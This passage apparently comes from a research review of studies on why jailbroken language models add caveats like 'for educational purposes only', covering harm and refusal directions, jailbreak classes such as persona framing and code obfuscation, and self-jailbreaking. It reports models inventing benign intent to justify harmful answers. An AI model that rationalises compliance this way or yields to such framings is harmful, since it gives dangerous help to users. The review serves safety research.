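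Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found more evidence that jailbreaks can weaken the harm signal itself. They tested 24 types of jailbreak on Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, using 352 harmful prompts. To build the harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT turn each harmful request into a harmless one while keeping most of its words and structure. This controls for vocabulary better than comparing harmful requests with unrelated prompts. Harmful requests without a jailbreak had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with the direction, and successful jailbreaks had significantly lower similarity.

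Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) extended the study to seven models and 26 types of jailbreak in a peer-reviewed version under the same title. Effective jailbreaks lowered the harm signal in most of the models, but the size of the drop was not clearly related to how well a jailbreak worked. If jailbreaks worked only by hiding the harm, more successful attacks should have produced larger drops.

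The researchers also calculated the average change that each type of jailbreak made to the activations. These changes were similar across types, and removing the harmfulness direction from them made them only slightly less similar. Successful jailbreaks therefore seem to share something besides a weaker harm signal, and some of them may act on refusal more directly.

Part of the disagreement may come from where the two teams read the activations. Zhao and colleagues list the 2024 preprint by Ball and colleagues among studies that used the last token of the whole input, where refusal dominates. If that is right, some of the drop in "harmfulness" was really a drop in refusal. But Ball and colleagues say they used the last token of the instruction, so the criticism may not apply. They checked their direction by showing that it could make a model refuse harmless questions. Both of Zhao's directions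 can do that, however, so the check doesn't distinguish harmfulness from refusal.

A weaker harm signal might still be strong enough to produce a caveat. But the results rule out the simple version of the recognition view, in which no jailbreak affects how well the model detects harm.

### Models trained to comply

Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests offers another test, because it can remove refusals without any special wording in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that this training left the harm signal for harmful requests almost unchanged, even though the model now accepted requests it would have refused before. They suggest that fine-tuning may mainly affect the surface style of the response.

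That fits both the habit view's account of shifted tokens and the possibility that models learn to represent harm in pretraining.

In *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared three ways of making Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests: training by reward, training on example answers, and directly editing the model. On two sets of requests, the models produced by all three methods scored at least about 4.6 out of 5 for harmful compliance. The original Qwen scored 1.04 and 1.60.

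The researchers then asked each model to assess harmful requests instead of answering them. Each model judged whether a request violated policy, whether a safe assistant should refuse it, and how far it sought usable harmful guidance. The reward-trained models judged the requests much as the original models did, even though they complied with the same requests when asked directly. The judgements of the models trained on example answers deteriorated sharply. Direct editing had little effect on Llama's judgements but weakened Qwen's.

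Instructing the reward-trained models to reflect on safety standards before answering reduced their harmful compliance almost to its original level. The same instruction had much less effect on the models trained on example answers. So the reward-trained models could still use what they retained about harm, at least when the prompt drew attention to it. Such a model might well comply with a request and warn about it in the same answer.

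The self-assessments are weaker evidence than they look because they covered only harmful requests, so a model that called every request harmful would also have done well. The reward-trained models may have done this, since they had become unusually willing to go along with whatever a prompt contained. On a test with questions about things that don't exist, they accepted the false premise at least 97% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the original Qwen and 16.0% for the original Llama. A test that mixed harmful and harmless requests would show whether the models could still tell them apart.

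The collapse after training on example answers is also hard to interpret, because the same models became much worse at following instructions. Qwen's instruction-following score fell from 68.9 to 24.9, and Llama's from 60.3 to 23.6. The models may have lost the ability to complete the assessment rather than the ability to register harm. This could reconcile the result with that of Zhao and colleagues, who measured activations instead of relying on the model's report. The training also differed between the studies, and Kabir and Tiganj caution that they tested only two models and did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

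### The harm signal during the answer

A model that misses the harm in a persuasive request might still detect it once harmful text begins to appear in its answer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for harm and refusal signals in the answer as well as the prompt. Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

They calculated the prompt directions from 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, using the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a standard test set, and the harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. For answers, they averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens, which is usually a sentence or two. They compared benign answers, refusals, and harmful answers that they obtained by suppressing the model's refusal. If h̄ is the average activation for one kind of answer, the directions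 are

v_harm = h̄_harmful − h̄_benign

v_refusal = h̄_refusal − h̄_harmful

with each scaled to length 1.

Chua and colleagues then measured these signals in three classes of successful jailbreak. Persona framing has the model play a character, rewriting rephrases the request to sound acceptable, and code obfuscation presents it as a programming task. The table shows the results for a late layer of Llama, where the harm and refusal directions were most distinct.

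| Attack class | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Present | Suppressed | Both strong, as in other harmful answers |
| Rewriting | Suppressed | Present | Both strong, as in other harmful answers |
| Code obfuscation | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker, but distinct from benign answers |

Rewriting harmful requests even pushed the harm signal in the prompt below its level for benign requests. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewritten requests resembled educational or safety-minded text. But the signal was strong once the model was writing the answer. This helps the recognition view explain caveats in responses to the persuasive prompts that looked harmless in Zhao's experiments, because a caveat that comes after the harmful text has begun could still reflect a harm signal.

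In Qwen, the harm and refusal signals in the prompt followed a less regular pattern. They remained moderate to high under persona framing and rewriting, while code obfuscation again looked benign. During the answer, the results were much like Llama's.

The evidence for code obfuscation is ambiguous. Chua and colleagues report a moderate signal during the answer in their results, but in discussing limitations they write that the models treat this attack as "fully benign" in both the prompt and the answer. Their measurements support the more modest claim that some signal returns but is weaker than for the other attacks.

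Similar directions also appeared in Mistral-7B, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B, bringing the total to five model families. In each family, the harm and refusal directions during the answer were distinct to some degree, and each was positively related to its counterpart in the prompt. The separation was less consistent in the prompt and clearest in Llama and Gemma. The replication covered only the directions, so the comparison of attacks rests on Llama and Qwen. All five families are open models from before 2025, so the results may not carry over to current commercial systems.

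### What the signal in the answer may be tracking

Chua and colleagues conclude that a model "recognizes harmful content while it is generating that content", but the way they built the response direction leaves other explanations open. Their sample benign answer recommends books on Roman history, while their sample harmful answer agrees to explain how to make a weapon and starts giving instructions. These answers differ in subject, format and opening words as well as in harmfulness.

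A direction built from such answers could respond to weapons and crime as topics, or to the style of step-by-step instructions. Activation along it would then rise during a harmful answer even if the model did not distinguish dangerous instructions from a historian's account of the same weapon. The weaker signal under code obfuscation also fits this explanation, because text laid out as a program looks less like the harmful examples, whatever its content.

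This problem affects the refusal direction less, because that direction is computed by comparing refusals with harmful answers to harmful prompts, and the topic is roughly the same on both sides. Researchers could reduce the problem for the harmfulness direction by comparing dangerous instructions with safe ones on a related subject and in the same format. Ball and colleagues did something similar for prompts, changing the harmfulness but keeping most of the wording.

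Qwen's results are also harder to interpret. In a late layer, its harm and refusal directions during the answer had a cosine similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.27 in Llama, so measuring a "harm signal" in Qwen's answer would also mean measuring a good deal of refusal. Qwen's harm direction in the answer had a cosine similarity of only 0.31 with its harm direction in the prompt, so the two may be less alike than their shared name suggests.

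The timing of the signal is also uncertain. Chua and colleagues plotted each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked, because the peaks came at different points in the answer. This is a reasonable way to check whether a signal appears at all, but it doesn't show that the signal was strong where a caveat would begin.

These objections don't make it unlikely that caveats express recognition of harm. Zhao's harmfulness direction passed a test with alarming words and changed the model's answers to a question about harm. In Llama, the response direction lines up with a prompt direction built in much the same way. A model that can distinguish harmful requests can probably distinguish at least some harmful answers, but the measurements during the answer are weaker evidence of recognition than those in the prompt.

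### From a signal to a caveat

Even a genuine harm signal may not cause the caveat. A dangerous topic could raise the signal and separately trigger a phrase that the model learned for that topic. The signal and the caveat would then appear together, but weakening the signal would not remove the caveat.

The caveat might also come from the refusal signal. In Chua's experiments, both refusal and harm signals were strong during answers to prompts that used persona framing or rewriting. Chua and colleagues think the refusal signal comes too late to change the course the prompt has already set. A sentence such as "I cannot condone this" could be a fragment of that failed refusal, while a model that refuses at a sentence boundary may be one in which the refusal signal did change the course. The tendency to refuse would then be the immediate cause of the caveat, though recognition of harm could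 still be an earlier cause.

Chua and colleagues did intervene on the models, though with a different aim. They fine-tuned them so that harm and refusal signals would rise together on harmful material. Llama's average attack score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.430 to 0.092. Some of this drop came from ordinary refusal training. In a comparison on three attacks, refusal training combined with a measure to preserve the model's general abilities reduced the score from 0.492 to 0.233. Linking the signals reduced it to 0.120. Code obfuscation, which had produced the weakest signals, remained the hardest attack to stop.

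The result suggests that developers can use the harm signal to produce refusals. It doesn't show what the signal did before they changed the model, and it provides little evidence about caveats. The grading scale combines warnings and disclaimers with the amount of harmful content in a single score. Zhao and colleagues measured refusal phrases and one-word answers about harm, which don't isolate caveats either.

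To test by steering whether the harm signal causes caveats, researchers would need to stop jailbroken answers at the same point, change the signal, and count the caveats that follow. They would need to repeat this with the refusal direction to see which of the two affects caveats. They would also need to count full refusals, because a stronger harm signal might turn some caveated answers into refusals and so make caveats look rarer.

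A comparison with unrelated directions would matter here too. *Mood Matters* reports that steering switched responses to refusals for an average of 18.21% of harmful prompts not phrased as commands, probably because many were already close to the boundary. In the 2024 study by Ball and colleagues, a random direction stopped 60% of previously successful attacks of one type but had no effect on another type.

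Existing results suggest where a causal link is most likely. With persona framing, Llama's harm signal is present before the answer starts, so it could produce a warning in the opening sentence. With rewriting, the signal appears only during the answer, so a caveat expressing it should tend to come later. Code obfuscation should produce fewer caveats because the signal is weaker, though a trained habit would have the same effect if models rarely learn to put moral remarks in code.

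The type of caveat also matters. The warning "This could seriously injure someone" expresses what a harm signal might plausibly represent. "For educational purposes only" gives a reason for the answer, which a signal that the content is dangerous would not supply by itself.

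## The case that "educational purposes" echoes the request or justifies the answer

When a model says its answer is "for educational purposes only", it may be echoing a reason given by the user, who framed the request as research, fiction or teaching. The phrase would then show neither a general habit nor recognition of harm. Alternatively, the model may produce the reason itself as a justification, which would make it more likely to comply by lowering its estimate of the harm.

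In one example from Kakkar and colleagues, a request to Gemma-2-9B for a guide to trapping wild birds began with a remark about well-known ornithologists. The model wrote that the user wanted to learn "for educational purposes", echoing the request's scholarly framing, and then declined. In another of their examples, Mistral-7B received a request for help with a fake passport for travel. The model called its answer "for educational purposes only" and then gave materials and steps. That request hadn't mentioned education, so the phrase can't be an echo. It could be a justification, or a stock phrase that Mistral had learned for this sort of topic.

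### Copying a frame from the prompt

Language models tend to reuse words from their prompts. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 XL and four Llama models factual questions with other text in front. When the word "Asia" came before "Greece is located on the continent of", the wrong answer "Asia" became more likely. Even a random word became more likely after appearing in the prompt. Such words usually started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the added text could multiply that by 10 to 100.

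The researchers linked the effect to between 3% and 10% of the models' attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. With these heads switched off, the models answered much as they did without the added text. A word with a 0.1% probability is still unlikely to appear after a hundredfold increase, but "educational" already fits naturally into a caveat, so a smaller increase could be enough for it to appear.

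A model can also adopt the purpose a prompt gives it without copying the prompt's words. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to answer 80 claims with a rhetorical fallacy, such as a personal attack on the person making the claim. Given a plain request, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 37.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 refused 32.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 never refused. When the prompt cast the model as a debate coach writing examples for students, no model refused more than 0.6% of the time. In between 89.2% and 99.1% of the coaching answers, the model named the fallacy it had used.

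DeepSeek's results suggest that the coaching frame caused most of its labels. DeepSeek named the fallacy in 19.3% of all its answers. Three of the 15 prompt templates used the coaching frame, and DeepSeek named the fallacy in at least 89.2% of its answers to those, so it did so in at most about 2% of its answers to the other prompts. Most of the other prompts also contained the fallacy's name, so DeepSeek could have copied it but rarely did. It seems to have responded to the teaching purpose and not just to the vocabulary.

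However, labelling a fallacy is only roughly comparable to adding a caveat, because naming the fallacy is part of writing a good example for students and the harm is mild. The frames also differed in role and output format, as well as in stated purpose. Kanke used two language models to score the answers and did not check the scores against human judgements.

Stating a benign purpose doesn't always reduce refusals much. In an experiment on eight models, *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) changed the stated goal of 13 requests from misleading others to improving the quality of a document. The refusal rate fell only from 44.2% to 41%, and the confidence interval for the change included zero. The study also rewrote requests to change other features, and across all the rewrites, models still recognized at least 94% as misconduct. A model could therefore repeat a user's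 respectable purpose and still recognize what is wrong with the request.

### A control for echoing

To measure echoing, researchers can give a model the same harmful request with and without an educational frame and count the answers in each set that contain "educational purposes." Suppose the phrase appears in 50 of 100 framed answers and 20 of 100 plain ones. The frame then accounts for the difference of 30, but the phrase must have another explanation in the 20 plain answers, such as habit or justification.

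Claude and GPT-5.5 refused about a third of Kanke's plain requests but almost none of the coaching ones, so counting only compliant answers would compare different sets of requests. One solution is to use only the requests that a model answers in both the plain and coaching forms.

Two more frames would help separate the explanations. If the user describes a lesson without using the word "educational" and the phrase is just as common, the model is responding to the meaning of the frame. If the user asks for a short story, an echoing model should write "for fictional purposes", while a model with a fixed habit should still write "educational".

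Researchers can also measure the pull towards a word without waiting for the model to write it. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the formula

Δ = log p(w | c, q) − log p(w | q)

where w is a word in the added context c, and q is the original query. A positive Δ means that the context made the word more likely. In this case c would be the educational frame and w the word "educational", and researchers could take the measurement just after the model has written "This is for".

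### Reasoning models that supply their own reasons

The best evidence that "educational purposes" justifies the answer comes from requests that contain no such phrase to echo. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested nine reasoning models that developers had made by training existing models further on harmless material such as mathematics and code. The original models gave harmful answers to less than 5% of 313 plainly harmful requests, while the reasoning versions did so for between 60% and 95%.

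Depending on the model, about 20% to 60% of these harmful answers had a reasoning trace with at least one sentence justifying compliance. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the user had not attempted a jailbreak. When one model was asked for a way to steal customers' card details from a shop, its reasoning trace included the assumption that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this.

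Yong and Bach then classified 100 such traces by hand, drawn from five models (Nemotron, Phi-4-mini, R1-Qwen, rStar-Coder and s1.1-32B). The mix of types varied between models, but assumptions of benign intent, hypothetical situations and claims about positive outcomes were among the most common. "Educational purposes" was a separate category and not among these three. The table gives the average changes in two internal scores after a sentence of each type.

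| Type | What the model supposes | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign intent | The user has a good reason for asking | +2.8 ± 0.7 | −4.1 ± 0.5 |
| Hypothetical situation | The question is only hypothetical | +4.4 ± 0.9 | −3.5 ± 0.6 |
| Positive rationalization | The answer could do some good | +3.2 ± 0.8 | −3.3 ± 0.4 |
| Legal speculation | The law may allow an exception | +2.6 ± 0.9 | −1.9 ± 0.3 |
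| Educational purposes | The answer is for study or research | +3.5 ± 0.7 | −3.1 ± 0.5 |
| Fictional scenario | The answer is for a story | +2.9 ± 1.0 | −3.0 ± 0.6 |

Every type of excuse raised compliance and lowered perceived harmfulness. The educational excuse had a fairly typical effect and seems special only in that it is also a familiar caveat.

These excuses don't seem to have come from the reasoning training. Yong and Bach did not find frequent words such as "education", "fiction" and "hypothetical" in the 1,000 examples that turned a Qwen model into s1.1. But Qwen could have learned them earlier, in pretraining or fine-tuning, so the result doesn't rule out a trained habit.

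### How Yong and Bach measured perceived harmfulness

The scores come from difference-of-means directions. Yong and Bach found the one for perceived harmfulness in the original Qwen model and then applied it to s1.1-7B:

1. Ask the model whether each of 100 alarming-sounding questions from XSTest is safe. Use five pairs of standing instructions, with one in each pair telling the model to see every request as harmful and the other telling it to see every request as benign.
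2. Keep the answers that follow the instruction, and use their activations to calculate a direction vₗ from "benign" to "harmful" for each layer l.
3. At the end of a sentence in the reasoning trace, take the activation hₗ and calculate the score ⟨hₗ, vₗ⟩ / ‖V‖, where V joins the directions from all layers into one long vector.
4. Compare the scores before and after the sentence, averaged over the layers.

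They found the compliance direction in a similar way, with instructions to help or refuse.

The scores might change after any sentence, so the researchers also ran a comparison on 102 hand-checked cases. They stopped the model at a self-jailbreaking sentence and regenerated that sentence until it no longer argued for complying. The original sentences raised compliance by 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacements changed compliance by −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by 0.1.

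Since the earlier text was identical, the sentence must have caused the difference in scores. The difference is harder to interpret, because the activation at the end of a sentence about a student doing research may partly reflect the sentence's innocent words instead of a new estimate of the original request.

The level of the score is also hard to interpret because it depends on how the direction was built. Before the reasoning began, harmful requests scored as safe with the direction built from answers but as strongly unsafe with one built from prompts. In the one trace that Yong and Bach examined with both methods, perceived harmfulness fell at the self-jailbreaking sentences each time, so the fall is more reliable than the level.

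In a further experiment by Yong and Bach, s1.1-7B refused more often when they added the harmfulness direction straight after a self-jailbreaking sentence. This fits the claim that the model complies more readily when it perceives a request as less harmful, but Zhao and colleagues found that adding such a direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests. Yong and Bach also attached self-jailbreaking sentences to harmful requests, which led the original Qwen model and models from other families to comply despite their safety training. So the wording itself has some effect, though in that experiment the excuse was part of the user's request, like the frames in the echo version.

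### What a little safety training changed

Yong and Bach also retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples of safety reasoning mixed into its 1,000 ordinary ones. Each safety example paired a harmful request with reasoning about the request and the relevant policy, followed by a refusal. The rate of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9% on the original test and from 90.7% to 19.7% on a harder set of jailbreaks. The model's reasoning ability did not decline.

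About 37% of the retrained model's safe outputs still contained a self-jailbreaking attempt in the reasoning. One trace about a computer virus raised the possibility that the user might be curious or in "an educational setting", but concluded that it was better to refuse. The internal compliance score had fallen, which suggests that such an excuse succeeds mainly when the model is already inclined to comply.

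### A purpose stated before the content or after it

A justification can only affect text that comes later. Let x be the request, r a statement of purpose and a the harmful content. If the statement comes first, the probability of the two together is

p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

and if the content comes first, it is

p(a | x) × p(r | x, a)

If r comes before the content, the model predicts the content partly from r, so r can make the content more likely or change how detailed it is. If r comes after, it can't affect the content, but a closing "for educational purposes only" may still influence the next answer in the conversation or make the content look more acceptable to a reader.

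An opening statement may or may not have influenced the rest of the answer. Researchers can test this by deleting the statement, or replacing it with a neutral sentence of similar length, and letting the model continue. If the model supplies the same content just as often, the statement wasn't needed.

Reasoning models complicate the distinction because they may plan a closing caveat before they start the answer. In one trace from Yong and Bach, s1.1-7B responded to a request for a website promoting white supremacy by planning to provide general information while stressing that the content was illegal and harmful. It then gave instructions. A planned warning can help justify an answer before the model writes the warning itself.

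Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found that this pattern was common. They tested five reasoning models on harmful requests, including jailbreaks, and examined cases where the model identified the risk and then gave an unsafe answer. They judged that in 57% to 59% of these cases the model assumed a warning or disclaimer would be enough to deal with the harm, and that in 37% to 41% it reinterpreted the user's purpose as benign, for example as educational or theoretical. The remaining 2% to 5% involved faulty logic.

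On this account, even an ordinary safety warning can serve as a justification. But a warning followed by an answer doesn't show that the model treated the warning as a reason to answer, unless its reasoning makes that connection. Some of the educational reinterpretations may also echo the request, because the jailbreaks in the set can themselves use an educational framing.

Kakkar and colleagues found that in 70% of the traces that reached harmful content, the five sentences before it contained neither an excuse nor any safety language. This counts against the idea that models usually need an excuse to proceed. However, the measure misses later excuses because it treats breaking a harmful task into steps as the start of harmful content, and models often do this early. The s1.1-7B trace about the website, for example, broke down the task before turning to educational purposes. An excuse that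 comes this late can still affect the final answer.

### Whether an excuse implies recognition

Supporters of the recognition view can reply that a model would not need an excuse if it had nothing to justify. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) applies criminology to language models, drawing on Sykes and Matza's theory that offenders mostly accept ordinary norms and use justifications to suspend them. If the theory also fits language models, "for educational purposes only" is indirect evidence that the model has registered a norm against answering.

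The traces seem to support this, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Yong and Bach report that in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model first reasoned correctly that the request was harmful or illegal. However, the instructions for detecting self-jailbreaking defined it as happening when the model clearly understands the harm, which favours cases where the model says so. When asked directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the harmful requests as unsafe, but this test contained only harmful requests, a weakness it shares with Kabir and Tiganj's self-assessments.

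A model can also learn the whole sequence of doubt, excuse and compliance from human writing. *HauntAttack* (2025) describes Grok 3 calling a request embedded in a maths problem dangerous and illegal, then continuing "for the sake of this exercise". The first remark looks like recognition of harm and the excuse echoes the format of the prompt, so a single answer can support two of the views.

A more general objection is that written reasoning may not show what drives the answer. Before s1.1-7B wrote any reasoning, its activations at the end of the prompt already leaned strongly towards compliance, while those of the original Qwen model leaned strongly against it. The excuse may therefore have been a by-product of a decision that was already largely settled. The same doubt exists about people, since researchers still disagree, after decades of work, about whether offenders' justifications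 help cause their offences.

Some evidence suggests that the excuses do affect the answer. Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which reasoning models became much safer when researchers forced them to answer without thinking, as we would expect if the models' own excuses were helping them to comply. But this also removes everything else in the reasoning, including the planning of the harmful answer. A sharper test would replace only the excuse and count how often the final answer changes from compliance to refusal.

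## Whether warnings name the particular harm

The wording of a warning limits what could have triggered it. "Please use this information responsibly" fits an answer about forgery as well as one about poison, so a coarse trigger, such as a sign that the topic is sensitive, is enough to produce it. "The pharmacist who accepts this could lose her licence" fits very few answers, so a model that regularly puts such sentences in the right places must be using information about what the answers contain.

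Generic warnings are only weak evidence that a model failed to recognize the harm, because it could register the harm in detail and still write a stock phrase. A doctor who knows exactly what a drug does may likewise only say "be careful with these". Warnings that fit the particular harm are more informative, because they count against the idea that a single general signal of danger triggers a single phrase.

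Answers that comply may also contain fewer specific warnings than the model could write. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risky tasks, grades their reasoning about risk on a scale from no awareness to predicting the harm that would follow. Unsafe actions were much rarer when models explicitly assessed the risk than when they noticed it only superficially. If chat models behave similarly, those that work out the harm in detail will refuse more often, and the caveats on harmful answers will come mostly from cases where the model noticed the risk only vaguely. The *AURA-Eval* result is a correlation, though, and more capable models may simply be better at both describing risks and avoiding them.

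### Hazard warnings and moral warnings

A model can write "these fumes are toxic" from knowledge of the topic alone, since the sentence also appears in manuals. It may include the warning as one more fact about a solvent, like the boiling point, without recognizing that the user plans to hurt someone.

Whether a request is dangerous to the user is also separate from whether it is wrong. Felling a tree is dangerous but usually innocent, while forging a reference is wrong but physically safe. The table gives an example of each combination.

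| | Physically safe for the user | Physically dangerous for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | Writing a birthday card | Felling a tree |
| Wrongful | Forging a reference | Stealing live electrical cable |

A model that warns about the tree and the cable but not the reference is responding to physical danger. If it warns about the reference and the cable but not the tree, it is responding to something closer to wrongfulness, although it may only have learned what the law forbids. The cable theft is the most informative case because a warning about it could name either kind of harm. "You could be electrocuted" is a hazard warning that an electrician's manual would also contain. "A hospital could lose power" is a moral warning, or at least one about other people, and a model would need to take the effects of the theft into account to write it.

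Much of the published material on caveats can't be used to separate the two kinds, because it concerns people who may harm themselves. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, for example, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that tests online platforms, quotes a harmful answer about dieting. The answer warns that the diet is "not safe to follow in real life without medical supervision" and describes the plan as only an illustration. The first is a fairly general hazard warning, and the second is a statement of purpose. Neither is a moral remark, but we wouldn't necessarily expect one, since the person at risk is the user.

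For these reasons, a warning about a victim or an offence is better evidence of harm recognition than a warning about the user's safety. The evidence is stronger if the request didn't mention the victim or the offence, because the model can't have copied it from there. Even so, a model may have read many articles about fraud that describe people losing their savings, so knowledge of the topic could produce some warnings about victims, just as it could produce some warnings about fumes.

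### Counting refusal phrases in harmful answers

In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2026) tested nine models with four jailbreak methods. In nearly every case, the models gave harmful answers more often when they reasoned first. About a third of the harmful responses mentioned educational purposes, and about 80% contained at least one string from a list of refusal phrases. Yang takes these phrases to mean that the models knew the requests were harmful and answered anyway.

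The list is too broad to support that conclusion. It contains "unethical" and "is illegal and unethical", but also "is not", "never", "I must", "As an" and "Hello!". A response containing "the mixture is not ready yet" would count as one in which the model recognized the harm. If the search ignores word boundaries, as simple string searches do, it also matches "never" in "whenever" and "is not" in "this note".

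Long responses also have more chances to match. If each sentence has a probability q of containing a listed string by accident, and we treat the sentences as independent, the probability that a response of n sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each sentence had a 3% chance of matching (an invented value for q), a 50-sentence response would match 78% of the time even if the model had registered no harm. Length matters here because Yang also found that harmful responses tended to have longer reasoning.

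The 80% figure covers only harmful responses. Without the same count for harmless responses of similar length, there is no way to tell whether 80% is unusually high.

Yang also used the same list to detect harmful responses by keyword and compared the results with human labels on 1,440 responses. The keyword method had a precision of only 60%, the lowest of the methods compared. Yang attributes this to models discussing law and ethics while reasoning, which triggers the keywords. If so, some of the strings behind the 80% figure probably come from the reasoning trace and not from a caveat in the final answer.

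Some of the matches must be real caveats. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) points out that a model sometimes writes a standard refusal phrase, adds "but" or "however", and then gives harmful content. But Yang's count combines these cases with accidental matches and doesn't show how many there are of each.

In the same paper, Yang also searched the reasoning for explicit safety checks and found them in 0.00% of traces from the Qwen3 models, 0.47% from the DeepSeek R1 Distill models and 0.28% from the closed models. If the models almost never checked whether a request was safe, it is harder to believe that 80% of the harmful responses show knowing compliance.

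But this second measure is too narrow. Yang designed it to test a defence that inserts a sentence about checking the user's input into the model's reasoning, and the example search strings, such as "First, I need to check if this content is safe", resemble that sentence. With the defence in place, the share of traces with a match rose to between 35% and 69%. The low figures without the defence show that models rarely use such wording on their own, but they could still recognize harm and word it differently. In one of Yang's examples of a harmful response, the model reasons that stealing personal information is illegal.

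So the true rate of knowing compliance could lie almost anywhere between the two figures. Neither count shows whether warnings name the particular harm, because "unethical" and "educational purposes" fit nearly any harmful answer. The example about personal information is more useful than either percentage because it names an offence, although the request may have named it first.

### Whether medical cautions vary with urgency

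*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* better tests whether a caution depends on the danger, in a domain where the users want nothing harmful. The researchers took 227 real patient queries from online consultation platforms. A doctor and a psychologist independently rated each query's urgency as low, intermediate or high, then resolved their disagreements. In July 2025, the researchers gave the queries to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which produced 908 answers.

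They then placed each answer in one of five categories:

1. no disclaimer or referral;
2. a general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor";
3. advice to see a professional if the symptoms persist or get worse;
4. advice to see a professional;
5. advice to do so urgently.

All four models gave stronger advice in response to more urgent queries, a statistically significant trend in each (P < .001). Of the 308 answers to low-urgency queries, 15 (5%) contained an urgent referral, compared with 198 of the 600 other answers (33%). Of the 160 answers to high-urgency queries, 4 fell below category 4, compared with 131 of the other 748.

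Something in the query affected how strongly these models urged the patient to get help, so they were not just attaching the same sentence to every medical answer. This is evidence for the behavioural claim that cautions change as the danger grows, at least when the danger is an illness and the user openly describes the symptoms.

However, the scale measures how strong the advice is, not whether it names the danger. "Seek medical attention immediately" is the right advice for both a heart attack and a snakebite. A model could learn to choose between mild and strong stock phrases by sorting queries into a few levels of seriousness, without representing what might happen to the particular patient.

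Topic may also account for part of the trend. None of the 27 dermatology queries was highly urgent, while both of the emergency medicine queries were. A model that had learned to use a relaxed tone for skin problems and a worried tone for emergencies would show some of the same pattern. The 85 general practice queries included 31 of low urgency, 38 of intermediate urgency and 16 of high urgency, so researchers could check whether the trend holds within that group. They would still need to separate the seriousness of a case from the alarming words patients use to describe it.

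The researchers recorded only the highest category that each answer reached. If a model wrote both "I am not a doctor" and "go to the emergency department", they put the answer in category 5 and did not record the disclaimer. The study therefore can't show whether the rate of general disclaimers changes with urgency. This scoring method also helps explain how 97% of answers could recommend a professional even though disclaimers about the model's own qualifications have become rare.

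GPT-4o did the final scoring, including for its own answers. On a sample of 240 answers, its agreement with two doctors was moderate to substantial (weighted κ from 0.415 to 0.707, depending on which model wrote the answers). The doctors agreed with each other somewhat more (0.583 to 0.756). Errors of this size make small differences between models unreliable, but they are unlikely to have produced the same trend in all four models.

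### What studies of harmful answers have coded

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have coded whether the warnings in harmful answers name the particular harm. The closest studies record whether a warning is present or how strong it is.

Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025), in *Code Red!*, gave 70 models 509 harmful programming requests about malware, copyright infringement, and unfair or dangerous uses of software. Their labels separate answers with a warning from answers without one. Warnings were more common for malware than for copyright, but a model could produce that difference by adding the same sentence more often to answers about malware. The topics also differed in how often models refused or gave harmless information, so the comparison doesn't isolate what makes a model add a warning when it complies.

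Al-Kaswan and colleagues also tested some models that developers had fine-tuned on data filtered to exclude refusals and "AI moralisations", which might be expected to remove a trained habit of warning. These models gave more harmful answers than most, yet they still often added warnings or offered harmless alternatives. The researchers suggest that some earlier safety training had survived, or that the filtering had missed some examples. Either explanation fits a trained habit, but a surviving harm signal would also produce such warnings. The content of the warnings might have helped to distinguish the two, since a leftover habit would be more likely to produce stock phrases.

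Human labellers can overlook warnings. Two causes accounted for most of the disagreements in *Code Red!*, and one was that a labeller had missed a brief caution inside a long answer. Any study of what warnings say would first need to find these brief cautions.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, had GPT-4o grade warnings in answers about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. The four grades, from lowest to highest, are no warning, a bare acknowledgement of risk, a soft caution and an explicit warning. An answer can get the top grade by stating the danger, clearly discouraging the activity or giving a crisis line number. A statement of the danger might be specific to the harm, but discouragement or a crisis line number need not be, so even a full set of these grades wouldn't show whether the warnings fit the particular harm.

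Reports on ChatGPT and teenagers have a similar gap. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of conversations between the chatbot and researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity and then gave detailed, personalized plans. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes the large-scale version of the test, in which 53% of 1,200 responses were harmful. That percentage does not measure how well the warnings fitted the advice.

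Coding rules from research on hazard detection would also suit caveats. *GuardianBench* (2026) tests whether AI models for robots and other physical systems notice hazards in a scene. For each wrong verdict, a separate model checks whether the stated reasons mention the critical object and whether they cite the relevant rule or physical mechanism. Caveats could similarly be coded for whether they name the dangerous thing and whether they explain how it would cause harm. A warning such as "the fumes can damage your lungs" does both, while "be careful" does neither.

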